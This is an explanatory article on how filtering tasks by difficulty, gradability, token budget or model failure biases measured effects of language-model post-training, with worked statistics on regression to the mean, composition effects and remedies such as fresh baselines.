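# How the choice of tasks biases studies of what post-training does to language models

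## Why studies of post-training leave tasks out, and what can go wrong

After a large language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions, work through problems or refuse harmful requests. To find out what this post-training changes, researchers compare the model's scores on a set of tasks before and after. They rarely use every task they have. They drop problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, problems whose answers no program can check, and attempts that run too long. Their reasons are usually practical and often good, but the choice of tasks affects the result. A careless choice can create an apparent gain when the training did nothing, or hide a real one.

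### The training and the scores

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens, so it continues the text it is given. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It gave the name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training wrote two sentences about the president and stopped.

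Post-training is any training after pretraining. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, sorts it by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgments made by a person or by a second model that predicts what people like. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts and a program checks whether each one succeeded.

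Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates RLVR by asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and puts its final answer, 77, in a marked box. A short program extracts the number, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a coding problem, the program would run tests on the model's code. During training, the model writes several attempts at each of many problems, the program scores them, and an update to the model makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, but the model's working also goes unchecked, so a faulty sum that happens to give 77 earns the same reward as a correct one.

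A task is one problem of this sort together with a way of scoring the attempt. Some tasks are much larger than an arithmetic problem, such as fixing a bug in a software project, which is scored by running the project's own tests.

The base model is the model before the training under study. Verma and many others use the term only for the raw product of pretraining, but a study of a training step needs a name for the model that went into that step, which may already have had a good deal of training. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from raw pretrained models for its mathematics experiments and from models that already follow instructions for its coding experiments, and both are base models in the wider sense.

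Models normally choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same model may answer 77 on one attempt and 75 on the next. Its success rate on a task is the probability that it solves the task in one attempt, which researchers can only estimate from a finite number of attempts. Suppose a base model gets the correct answer, 77, in 4 of 16 attempts. Its estimated success rate is 25 percent, but another 16 attempts might well produce 2 successes or 7.

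Two scores summarise a model's results on a set of tasks. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves in one attempt, which over many samples approaches the average of its success rates on those tasks. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts, and it can be much higher. If the true success rate on the primes problem is 25 percent and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. Yue and colleagues treat pass@1 as a measure of average performance and pass@k, at large k, as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all.

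Every attempt also has a token budget, the most text the model may write before the software cuts it off. The primes problem takes seven additions. If the budget runs out after the fifth, the box is left empty and the reward is 0, even though every step so far was right. Budgets in real studies are far larger (Yue and colleagues allow 16,384 tokens in their main evaluations), but the problems also need longer solutions.

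### Reasons for leaving tasks out

Studies most often leave a task out because it is too easy or too hard for the model. When a model always solves a problem, or never does, all its attempts earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Many developers therefore test the base model on each candidate problem first and keep the problems it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, attributes this practice to at least half a dozen published models. If the test uses 16 attempts, for example, a problem needs between 4 and 12 successes to be kept. The primes problem, with 4 successes in 16 attempts, would qualify, but one more failed attempt would have excluded it.

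Test designers have a similar motive, since a problem that both models always solve cannot separate them.

The grading program also limits which tasks a study can use. It can check whether two numbers match, but it cannot easily judge a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and it struggles even with some short answers. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a system for mathematical reasoning, kept only problems with whole-number answers, because current checking programs often fail to match equal algebraic expressions whose factors are in a different order. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes first removing prompts with images, external links or no unique final answer, then removing trivial or degenerate problems.

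Studies also leave tasks out to save money. The model has to write a whole attempt before a program can grade it, and Verma reports that at scale this costs more than updating the model. Long attempts also strain the hardware. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains models to repair software, discarded attempts longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. These made up only 5 percent of the successful attempts but were disproportionately likely to exhaust the machines' memory. Such a rule removes a whole task if every successful attempt at it exceeds the limits.

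Together, these filters can remove most of the tasks. In *Magistral* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, the French company Mistral describes starting with 699,000 mathematics problems. Removing incomplete problems, proofs and questions in several parts left 501,000, and removing those that were too easy or too hard left 38,000, about one in eighteen of the original set. The developers ran the difficulty test twice, the second time with a stronger model, because they expected the weaker one to fail on many hard but valuable problems, which would then be discarded as unsolvable. Whether a problem is too hard depends on the model, so testing with a different model would have left a different set of problems.

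### Where a filter acts, and when

A task filter is any rule that decides which tasks enter training, testing or analysis. The same rule has different consequences in each place.

Filtering the training set changes the model. If the developers drop all proofs, the model is not trained to write them, and it may turn out better or worse as a result. A broad test that they chose independently of the filter will still measure the resulting model fairly, but it cannot show how the same method would have done with other training problems.

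Filtering the test set changes what a study measures without changing the model. If a study keeps only problems with whole-number answers, its scores measure performance on those problems, and extending the result to mathematical reasoning in general requires further argument.

Researchers apply the last filters during analysis, after training the model and collecting its attempts. They may drop attempts that hit the token budget, or compute accuracy only over the questions the model answered. These filters are the easiest to overlook, because they may appear in a published study only as a phrase such as "among completed responses".

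It also matters whether training can affect which tasks are included. Researchers can apply some rules before training starts, such as keeping only tasks with whole-number answers, or only tasks that the base model solved in 4 to 12 of 16 attempts. Both models are then tested on the same tasks, whatever the training does. Those tasks may be unrepresentative, and the base model's earlier scores on them may be misleading, but training did not affect which tasks were included. Training does affect this when researchers keep only the questions that the trained model answered.

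Some rules for excluding tasks or attempts depend on the trained model even when they are set in advance. A researcher can set a budget of 16,000 tokens before training, but which attempts exceed it depends on how much the trained model writes. Counting truncated attempts as failures keeps every task in the comparison and makes the budget one of the test conditions, whereas discarding them lets the training affect which attempts remain. Filters inside the training run can depend on the model in the same way. Magistral's developers removed problems that the model had come to solve completely and added harder ones as it improved, so the later training set depended partly on the earlier training. This is a sensible way to train, but the average reward during such a run is a poor record of progress because the problems change along with the model.

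### Three errors that recur

A study has selection bias when the cases it examines differ systematically from the cases its claim is about. In studies of post-training, this bias mostly takes one of three forms, all familiar from other fields.

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes only from a change in the mix of things being averaged. In April 2020, as the pandemic closed American businesses, average hourly earnings were about 8 percent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since the series began in 2006. *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth* (White House, 2021) attributes the rise to millions of low-paid workers losing their jobs and dropping out of the average, rather than to employers substantially raising pay. Howard, Rich and Tracy, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gave the same explanation.

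Leaving out hard problems can raise a model's average score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, which a model solves 90 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 10 percent of the time. Its average is 50 percent, but without 25 of the hard problems it would be 63 percent. If a researcher scores the base model on all 100 problems and the trained model only on the 75 it finished within budget, that 13-point difference will look like learning.

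Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme noisy score to score less extremely when they are measured again. Galton described it in 1886 in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, after finding that adult children's heights deviated from the average by only two thirds as much, on average, as their parents' heights did. A medical example is easier to connect with test scores. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. On the first occasion, 285 of them had high readings. A clinic would typically call back only those 285, and their average was more than 2 points lower on the second occasion because some of their first readings had been high by chance. Some of the other 715 people had higher blood pressure on the second occasion, but the clinic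 would not have measured them again.

The same thing can happen with the primes problem. The base model's true success rate on it is 25 percent, so it will fail four times in a row about one time in three. A researcher who collects "problems the base model cannot solve" after four attempts at each will therefore include many problems like this one. On new attempts, the base model would solve it a quarter of the time without any training. If the study compares the trained model with the old score of zero, it wrongly attributes those 25 points to training. Selecting problems for unusually high base-model scores causes the opposite error, making a real gain look smaller or even like a loss. Researchers can avoid both errors with a fresh baseline, a base-model score from new samples that played no part in selecting the tasks.

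The remaining error is to compare groups that the training has formed. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers e-mailed American election officials with a question about voting rules, under names that suggested either a Latino or a non-Latino white sender. Officials answered 70.5 percent of the messages with white names and 64.8 percent of those with Latino names. That comparison is sound, but the researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which they could do only for officials who had replied. If some brusque officials answer white senders curtly and ignore Latino ones, their replies lower the average friendliness for white senders alone, which can make it look as if Latino senders are treated more warmly. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort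 their experiments by sorting or dropping cases according to something the treatment could have changed.

Post-training can change whether a model answers at all. Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right, and after training it answers 90 and gets 45 right. Accuracy among answered questions has fallen from 75 to 50 percent, while correct answers have risen by half and wrong ones from 10 to 45. The two percentages describe different sets of questions, because each counts only the questions the model answered at that stage. A rate calculated only over cases where the model behaved in a certain way is a conditional measure. Research on honesty relies heavily on such measures, as does research on monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a specified behaviour or influence by reading a model's written reasoning. A typical example is the share, among answers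 that follow a hint, that openly credit it.

### What to ask of a result

Readers can catch most of these errors by checking which tasks, budget and baseline the researchers used to measure the effect. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call for similar scrutiny in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They argue that reported gains from RLVR often mix real improvement with the effects of a larger budget for the trained model, or of its greater tendency to attempt questions that the base model left unanswered.

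A study might report that training raised accuracy on hard problems from 0 to 25 percent. "Hard" may mean that the base model failed each problem four times, and the zero may come from those same attempts. If every problem in the set resembled the primes problem, the base model would score 25 percent when tested again. The trained model may also have had twice as many tokens as the base model, or the study may have left its truncated attempts out of the count.

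## Selecting test tasks by how often the base model solves them

Researchers who pick test tasks by difficulty usually rely on a pilot run, in which the base model attempts every candidate task a few times. This can cause two errors. First, the kept tasks may respond to training differently from the tasks left out, so a result that is correct for the kept tasks may be wrong for the larger pool. Second, the pilot scores are prone to regression to the mean, so scores on the kept tasks would tend to shift on a second run even without training. Running the base model again on the kept tasks corrects the second error but not the first.

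### How the mix of tasks sets the size of the gain

Suppose for now that the researchers know every success rate exactly. Their pool has four groups of tasks, and training changes the success rates like this:

| Group | Share of pool | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 30% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Fairly hard | 20% | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| Fairly easy | 20% | 60% | 80% | 20 |
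| Easiest | 30% | 95% | 96% | 1 |

Over the whole pool, the average success rate rises from 48.0 to 58.8 percent, a gain of 10.8 points. A study that keeps only the two middle groups, where the base model's success rate is between 20 and 80 percent, reports a gain of 22.5 points. A study of the hardest group reports 5 points, and one that drops only the easiest group reports 15. Each number is correct for its own tasks, but it is a mistake to read 22.5 points as the general effect of the training, or to compare it with another study's 5 points and conclude that the first study's method works better.

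The choice of tasks can even reverse a comparison within one study. Suppose a second training method adds 25 points in the hardest group, 10 in each middle group and 1 in the easiest. It gains 11.8 points over the whole pool, a point more than the first method. On the middle groups alone, it gains only 10 points, less than half the first method's gain.

The link between the kept tasks and the pool is simple arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, writes it as a weighted average. If W is the share of tasks left out, then

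gain on the pool = (1 − W) × gain on kept tasks + W × gain on excluded tasks.

In the example, W is 0.6 and the excluded tasks gain 3 points on average, so the pool gains 0.4 × 22.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 10.8. Even when nobody has tested the excluded tasks, the formula shows how large a loss on them would overturn a result. Here they would have to lose 15 points on average to cancel the pool's gain. That is unlikely, so the study can reasonably claim that training helped overall, but not by how much. With a larger W, a smaller average loss would be enough to overturn that claim. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks from knowledge graphs, product recommendation and document search, and found that seven excluded between 20 and 99.97 percent of the cases they were built from.

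A filter can also hide a gain. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model may improve a great deal on questions of a certain difficulty while its benchmark score barely moves, because the benchmark has few such questions. A test made up equally of the hardest and easiest groups above would show a gain of only 3 points. The paper proposes checking the widest gap between neighbouring questions when sorted by difficulty, and the distance between the benchmark's distribution of difficulty and the distribution the researchers care about.

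### Why pilot scores move back toward the average

In practice, researchers have only the noisy pilot scores. On new attempts, those scores move back toward the average by an amount that depends on the pool the tasks came from.

Let p be a task's true success rate, and suppose that the rates in the pool follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to

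pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and the mean is a/(a + b). With a = b = 1 the distribution is uniform, meaning that all success rates are equally common. With both parameters below 1, most tasks lie near 0 or near 1.

The probability that a task with success rate p yields exactly c successes in n independent attempts is proportional to pᶜ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two expressions gives the spread of true success rates among the tasks that scored c out of n:

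pᵃ⁺ᶜ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹.

This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + c and b + n − c, so the average true success rate of those tasks is

(a + c) / (a + b + n).

The result is a weighted average of the task's own score, c/n, and the pool's average, a/(a + b). The score's weight is n/(a + b + n), which grows with the number of pilot attempts but never reaches 1. The pool's average has the remaining weight.

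In a uniform pool, tasks that the base model solved 0 of 8 times have an average true success rate of (1 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 8), or 10 percent. If the unchanged model tries each of them eight more times, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 9/10 × 10/11 × … × 16/17, or 9/17, so it solves about 47 percent of these "unsolved" tasks at least once. This matters for any claim that training made impossible tasks possible. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives the general version of this calculation and uses it to predict success in new attempts at mathematics problems.

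Putting the average success rate of 10 percent into the usual formula for eight attempts, 1 − 0.9⁸, overstates the share of tasks the model solves at least once. The formula gives 57 percent, which would be right if every task had a success rate of exactly 10 percent. But many tasks have rates close to zero while a few have much higher ones, and extra attempts at the near-zero tasks rarely succeed.

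The other shortcut is to rely on the standard estimator of pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recommends it because putting an estimated success rate into the usual formula gives a biased answer. The estimator takes n attempts with c successes and calculates the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success. It is correct on average for a task chosen in advance. But it returns zero whenever c is zero, so it cannot correct the bias in a study that kept tasks because they had no successes.

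The figures of 10 and 47 percent assume a uniform pool. Real pools often have more tasks at the extremes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 ten times on each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The model got 906 of them wrong every time and 524 right every time, whereas a uniform pool would have put about 182 at each end. Setting a = b = 0.2 concentrates the success rates near 0 and 1. The tasks solved 0 of 8 times then have an average true success rate of only 2.4 percent, and the unchanged model solves about 13 percent of them at least once in eight new attempts. The false gain is smaller because the model almost never solves most of these tasks. To find its size, a researcher has to look at the whole pool, including the tasks the filter removed.

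### When the bias appears, and how a fresh baseline removes it

The pilot scores bias the result only if the study uses them twice, once to choose the tasks and again as the base model's result. The table assumes a uniform pool, eight pilot attempts per task and training that has no effect. The last column shows the change a study would report if it compared new attempts by the trained model with the pilot scores.

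| Tasks kept | Pilot score | True average | False change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All except those solved 8 of 8 times | 43.75% | 45% | +1.25 |
| Solved 1 to 7 times | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Solved 0 to 2 times | 12.5% | 20% | +7.5 |
| Never solved | 0% | 10% | +10 |
| Solved 8 of 8 times | 100% | 90% | −10 |

Dropping only the tasks that the model solved every time introduces little bias. Those tasks make up a ninth of the pool, and their pilot scores were 10 points too high on average. The pilot scores of the remaining tasks were 1.25 points too low on average. An error of that size matters for a study that reports a gain of 2 points, but not for one that reports a gain of 20.

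Keeping the tasks solved 1 to 7 times produces no bias on average because the pool is symmetric, so the lucky and unlucky scores cancel. The common rule of keeping tasks that the base model solved in 4 to 12 of 16 attempts does produce bias in a pool of mostly hard tasks with an average success rate of 25 percent (a = 1, b = 3). The kept tasks have an average pilot score of 41.8 percent but a true average of 38.4 percent. Because the pool has more hard tasks than easy ones, the kept set includes more hard tasks with lucky scores than easy tasks with unlucky scores. A study that used the pilot score as its baseline would measure a real gain of 3.4 points as zero.

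A fresh baseline, measured by running the base model again on the kept tasks, removes the bias in all of these cases. The new scores depend on each task's true success rate and not on luck in the pilot, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the base model's true average on those tasks. Suppose the base model scores 10 percent on a fresh run of the never-solved group, and training adds 5 points to every task. The trained model then scores 15 percent, which is a gain of 5 points over the fresh baseline but would look like a gain of 15 over the pilot score of zero.

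The argument doesn't assume a beta distribution or any other shape for the pool, but it does require the new attempts to use the same prompt, sampling settings, token budget and grader as the trained model's attempts. A fresh baseline does not remove the composition effect. In the four-group example, even a perfect baseline for the middle groups would give 22.5 points. Estimating the pool's 10.8 would require testing some of the excluded tasks and weighting the results to match the pool.

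### A rebuilt image test that was harder than it looked

A carefully worked-out example comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. After it had been in use for years, Recht and colleagues built a replacement test set, ImageNet-v2, to see whether classifiers had become too closely fitted to the original. The classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had chosen the images.

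Recht's team had taken care to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones. They showed each image to about ten annotators and recorded the share who agreed with its label. They then chose new images so that the distribution of these shares matched that of the original images. But the two sets came from different pools. The original images had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates came from searches of the photo site Flickr and included many poor ones. High agreement on a Flickr image was therefore more likely to be due to luck than the same level of agreement on an original image.

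Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins rigged to land heads with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins now have the same record as the rigged ones. Another ten flips would reveal the difference, which no analysis of the first ten could do.

They also worked out a simple model of the error. If the true agreement rates of the Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β), those of the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n annotators judge each image, the matched images follow a mixture of the two:

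n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, the result is a weighted average, with 71 percent of the weight on the original set and 29 percent on the unfiltered Flickr candidates. With 40 annotators, the weight on the Flickr candidates falls to 9 percent. The weights are calculated the same way as those for pilot scores, with the number of annotators in place of the number of attempts.

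To measure the error, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each image. Average agreement was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. In the data Recht's team had used for matching, the new images had slightly higher agreement, 73 percent compared with 71. The accuracy gap averaged 11.7 points across the classifiers Engstrom's team tested. Matching the images again with the new, less noisy judgments reduced it to 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced it to 4.6 points, and a model that directly estimated the spread of true agreement rates reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The remaining gap may come partly from differences among annotators, which their model ignores, and partly from real differences between the photographs.

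The same error is easy to make with language models. A researcher who worries that a model has memorised an old benchmark might write new problems and match the two sets by how often the base model solves each problem in a few attempts. If the new problems come from a harder source, the matched new problems will still be harder than the old ones, and the lower scores on them will look like evidence of memorisation.

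### Eight problems picked for one method's success

A small example from reinforcement learning research shows the same effect with selection in the opposite direction. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which of a trained model's choices account for its better results. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text except where the two models' preferred next tokens differ, which happens at about 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. They tested the base model, the trained model and the hybrid on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

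On eight of the problems, the base model and the trained model failed every time, while the hybrid succeeded at least once on each. The hybrid answered correctly in 12 of 128 attempts on these eight, or 9.4 percent. This score doesn't show that the hybrid can do things neither model can do alone, because the rule for choosing the problems guaranteed it at least 8 successes in 128, or 6.3 percent, regardless of its ability. When the researchers gave it 256 attempts per problem, its accuracy on the eight fell to 3.6 percent.

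Zhang and colleagues report the drop and do not count these problems as evidence that the hybrid goes beyond the trained model. The two zeros are no more reliable than the 9.4 percent, since they were also used to choose the problems. A fair comparison on these eight would need new attempts from every model whose score was used to choose them, so retesting only the base model, as is usually advised, would not have been enough.

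### Changes in individual questions between model versions

Researchers have begun to study which questions a model starts or stops answering correctly after an update, as well as how its average score changes. This work is affected by regression to the mean because it sorts questions by noisy scores and then measures how those scores change.

Cacioli compared two pairs of model versions, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on the same 2,000 questions with ten attempts at each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points in the first pair and 2.8 in the second. To find the questions on which accuracy had really changed, Cacioli used a measure from clinical psychology that counts a change only when it is large compared with the measurement error. By this measure, Llama 3.1 did better on 163 of the questions that Llama 3 rarely got right and worse on none of them, while it did worse on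 105 of the questions that Llama 3 nearly always got right and better on none.

Noise would produce this pattern, and two features of the design strengthen it. A score near zero can barely fall. Cacioli also left out questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right, so a question the old version always got wrong stayed in only if the new version got it right at least once. This makes improvement look more common among hard questions than it was.

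Cacioli accepts that regression explains the direction of change at the two extremes but argues that it cannot explain the differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Regression does not depend on subject, so it should not lower scores in physics for one family and in law for the other. The argument is a good one, and there is a more basic reason to accept it. Sorting questions by subject, unlike sorting them by their old scores, does not group the lucky ones together. Good and bad luck should therefore roughly cancel within a subject, so a net loss in physics needs some other explanation.

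The evidence on the number of changes is more mixed. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear if the versions were interchangeable. For Llama, 321 questions improved and 270 got worse, both well above 229, the threshold for the top 5 percent of shuffles. For Qwen, the threshold was 299, and the 306 improvements were just above it while the 254 losses were below it.

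Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a stronger test on commercial models. They ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 7.3 points, with 17 percent of the problems improving and 6 percent getting worse. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the average by 4.1 points, yet 9 percent of the problems improved. When Xu and Wu shuffled the labels, at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no changes, so noise is not a plausible explanation for the changes they found.

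Xu and Wu also kept selection separate from measurement. They used a small pilot to choose three benchmarks on which the models' scores could either rise or fall, then discarded the pilot data. They drew questions at random from two of the benchmarks and used every question from the third. Because they didn't select any question by its own score, regression to the mean could not bias the results. The composition effect remains, because they passed over several popular benchmarks that had too few questions with intermediate success rates. The share of changed questions would probably be lower on those benchmarks.

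### Tasks chosen because particular models fail them

Some benchmark builders keep a task only if certain named models fail it. Part of the resulting bias is regression to the mean, and scoring the models on new attempts will remove that part. The rest will remain however often the models are retested, because the tasks really are harder for those models than for others.

Suppose two deterministic models each solve 60 of 100 tasks. They both solve 40 of the tasks, each also solves 20 that the other fails, and neither solves the remaining 20. The models perform equally well on the full set, but on only the 40 tasks that the first model fails, the first scores zero and the second scores 50 percent.

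*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the examples a model fails can remove from a test whole skills that the task requires but the model already has. This is a serious problem for a study of post-training, because a model that fails every test task before training cannot get worse at any of them, so the study cannot detect anything the training damaged.

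The penalty can spread to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language-understanding test sets against one model at a time, then ranked a range of models on the remaining items. The ranking changed with the model used for filtering, and the filtered sets could be unfairly hard for models that shared its pretrained base. Shared pretraining may not explain all of the changes in rank. On two of the sets, filtering against strong models left every score between 35 and 45 percent, close enough that a few answers could change a model's rank.

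Using a panel of models instead of one reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Li explains this with a rule that keeps a question when fewer than a set number of panel members answer it correctly. One member's answer makes no difference for most questions. But when the other members are one correct answer short of that number, the question is kept if that member gets it wrong and dropped if it gets it right. A model's own answer can therefore add only questions it failed. On a coding benchmark, Li found that the penalty persisted when the same models answered in a different prompt format. Models outside the panel also had a modest penalty when half the panel came from the same line of models.

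*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) is a test of grammar in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote its sentences to fool language models into misjudging whether they were grammatical. A sentence qualified if it fooled at least two of five panel models, which came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. To measure directly how much this selection lowered the panel models' scores, the developers rescored every model on sentences that had fooled at least two panel models from outside a given family, and repeated this for each family. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

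Relative to other models, the scores of Meta's models rose by 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's by 0.07 each, and Google's by 0.02, while OpenAI's fell by 0.01. Meta's shift is substantial on a test where the best model scored 0.36. Two later xAI models had also been marked down, although neither had been on the panel. The developers had deliberately kept flagship models off the panel, and the families at the top of the ranking were barely affected.

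*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked for this kind of effect and found no clear one. Its filter worked in the other direction, keeping harmful medical questions that at least two of five models had refused to answer, which could have inflated the safety scores of those models' families. The families did score higher on average than three models from outside them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Only two of the five families scored well above the outside models, and two scored below them. The one model that was used in the filtering and also tested scored slightly lower than a model from the same family that was not used in the filtering.

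This is weak evidence that filtering is harmless. With only three outside models, the test could have missed a sizeable effect, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule one out. Comparing families also mixes up the effect of the filter with how safe the models already are. The *M-GATE* method avoids this by comparing each family with itself on sentences chosen with and without using that family.

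If a study of post-training uses only test tasks that the base model fails, comparing the trained model with the base model will tend to make the training look more effective than it is. Comparing the trained model with unrelated models will tend to make the training look less effective, because the trained model has probably inherited some of the weaknesses that made the base model fail those tasks.

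### Comparing the remedies

Drawing new samples is the simplest remedy for noisy selection, and fewer are needed than researchers might expect. An average over many tasks needs only a few new attempts at each. With 300 kept tasks and four new attempts per task, sampling noise gives the base model's average a standard error of at most 1.4 points. Claims about individual tasks need far more attempts per task, as Xu and Wu's 50 runs per question suggest.

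If researchers can't draw more samples, they can split the ones they have. With 16 pilot attempts per task, they can use eight to choose the tasks and the other eight as the baseline, then swap the halves and average the two results. Engstrom and colleagues did something similar with the original ImageNet-v2 judgments. They matched images using five annotators, checked the result against the rest, and found that the five had overstated agreement by 2 to 3 percent. Splitting keeps the baseline unbiased but makes the selection less precise, so the tasks chosen as hard are easier on average. In a pool where true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, tasks that the base model failed on all 16 attempts have an average true success rate of 5.6 percent, while tasks it failed on all eight average 10 percent.

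Shrinkage needs no extra attempts. It replaces each raw score c/n with the estimate (a + c)/(a + b + n), which pulls extreme scores toward the pool's average. Researchers have to estimate a and b from the pilot scores of the whole pool, before any filtering. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* does this for each model by finding the values that best fit its scores on 57 problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly fits a beta distribution to success rates to predict results at large numbers of attempts.

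Shrinkage depends on the assumed shape of the pool, and a single beta curve may fit a real pool badly. In the earlier examples, eight failures in a row could mean an average success rate of 10 percent or 2.4 percent, depending on a and b. Shrinkage is a reasonable way to reanalyse a published study if all its pilot scores are available, but fresh samples are safer in a new study.

An untrained comparison arm puts a copy of the base model through every step the trained model goes through except the training. Any gain the copy shows is an artifact. For a simple average, the arm is equivalent to a fresh baseline. It is more useful for complicated statistics, such as the number of problems gained and lost, where it is hard to predict how many changes noise would produce.

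Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, show why it is worth estimating success rates from many samples per problem. They tested an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem each time with sampling randomness switched off. The model appeared to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six, largely because the software processes requests in batches, which slightly changes the results. When they estimated success rates from 128 samples per problem, the same model appeared to have lost one problem and gained none.

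They then used eight attempts per problem to select 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, and measured the baseline again with 128 attempts per problem. The trained models lost between 88 and 106 problems that the base model had solved, while the untrained copy lost 8, so most of the losses were real. One run of an untrained copy is a noisy measurement, and Xu and colleagues found that relying on a single run had misled them about another statistic. They therefore pooled every test of the base model that their experiments already contained. For the AIME problems, eleven such tests gave them 1,408 attempts per problem.

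## Choosing answer formats and graders

After deciding how hard the test tasks should be, researchers have to choose an answer format and an automatic grader. The grader has to find an answer in the model's text before checking it, and training often changes where a model writes its answers. Even with a fresh baseline, the same grader may therefore find one model's answers reliably but often miss the other's on the same questions.

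### What short answers leave out

Keeping only tasks that a program can check excludes proofs and most open-ended writing. Tu and colleagues point to other goals that programs measure poorly or not at all, such as refusing only the requests that deserve refusal, or completing a task over several turns of conversation. Success on short answers may not carry over to any of these. For example, a faulty step would invalidate a proof even if it would not be graded in a short-answer test.

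Gains may not carry over even between different kinds of mathematical answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems and free-form answers. Minerva differs from the training problems in both subject and answer form, so the result does not show which difference mattered.

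Questions whose right answer is "unknown" or "no such thing exists" also tend to disappear, because dataset builders want a definite answer to store. Leaving them out can hide damage from training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. On false statements alone, fine-tuning on worked examples looked like a small improvement, raising the share of counterexamples found from 30 to 35 percent. But when given 347 true theorems in the same style of prompt, the fine-tuned model recognised none as true, whereas the base model had recognised 27 percent.

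### How guessing distorts comparisons

Short answers are also easy to guess. If each guess has a probability g of being right and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one of k guesses is right is

1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

For a question with four options, the chance g that a blind guess is right is 1/4, and at least one of eight blind guesses is right 90 percent of the time. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so g is 1/1,000, but at least one of 1,024 blind guesses is still right 64 percent of the time. A model can usually do better than blind guessing, since it can often tell roughly how large the answer should be.

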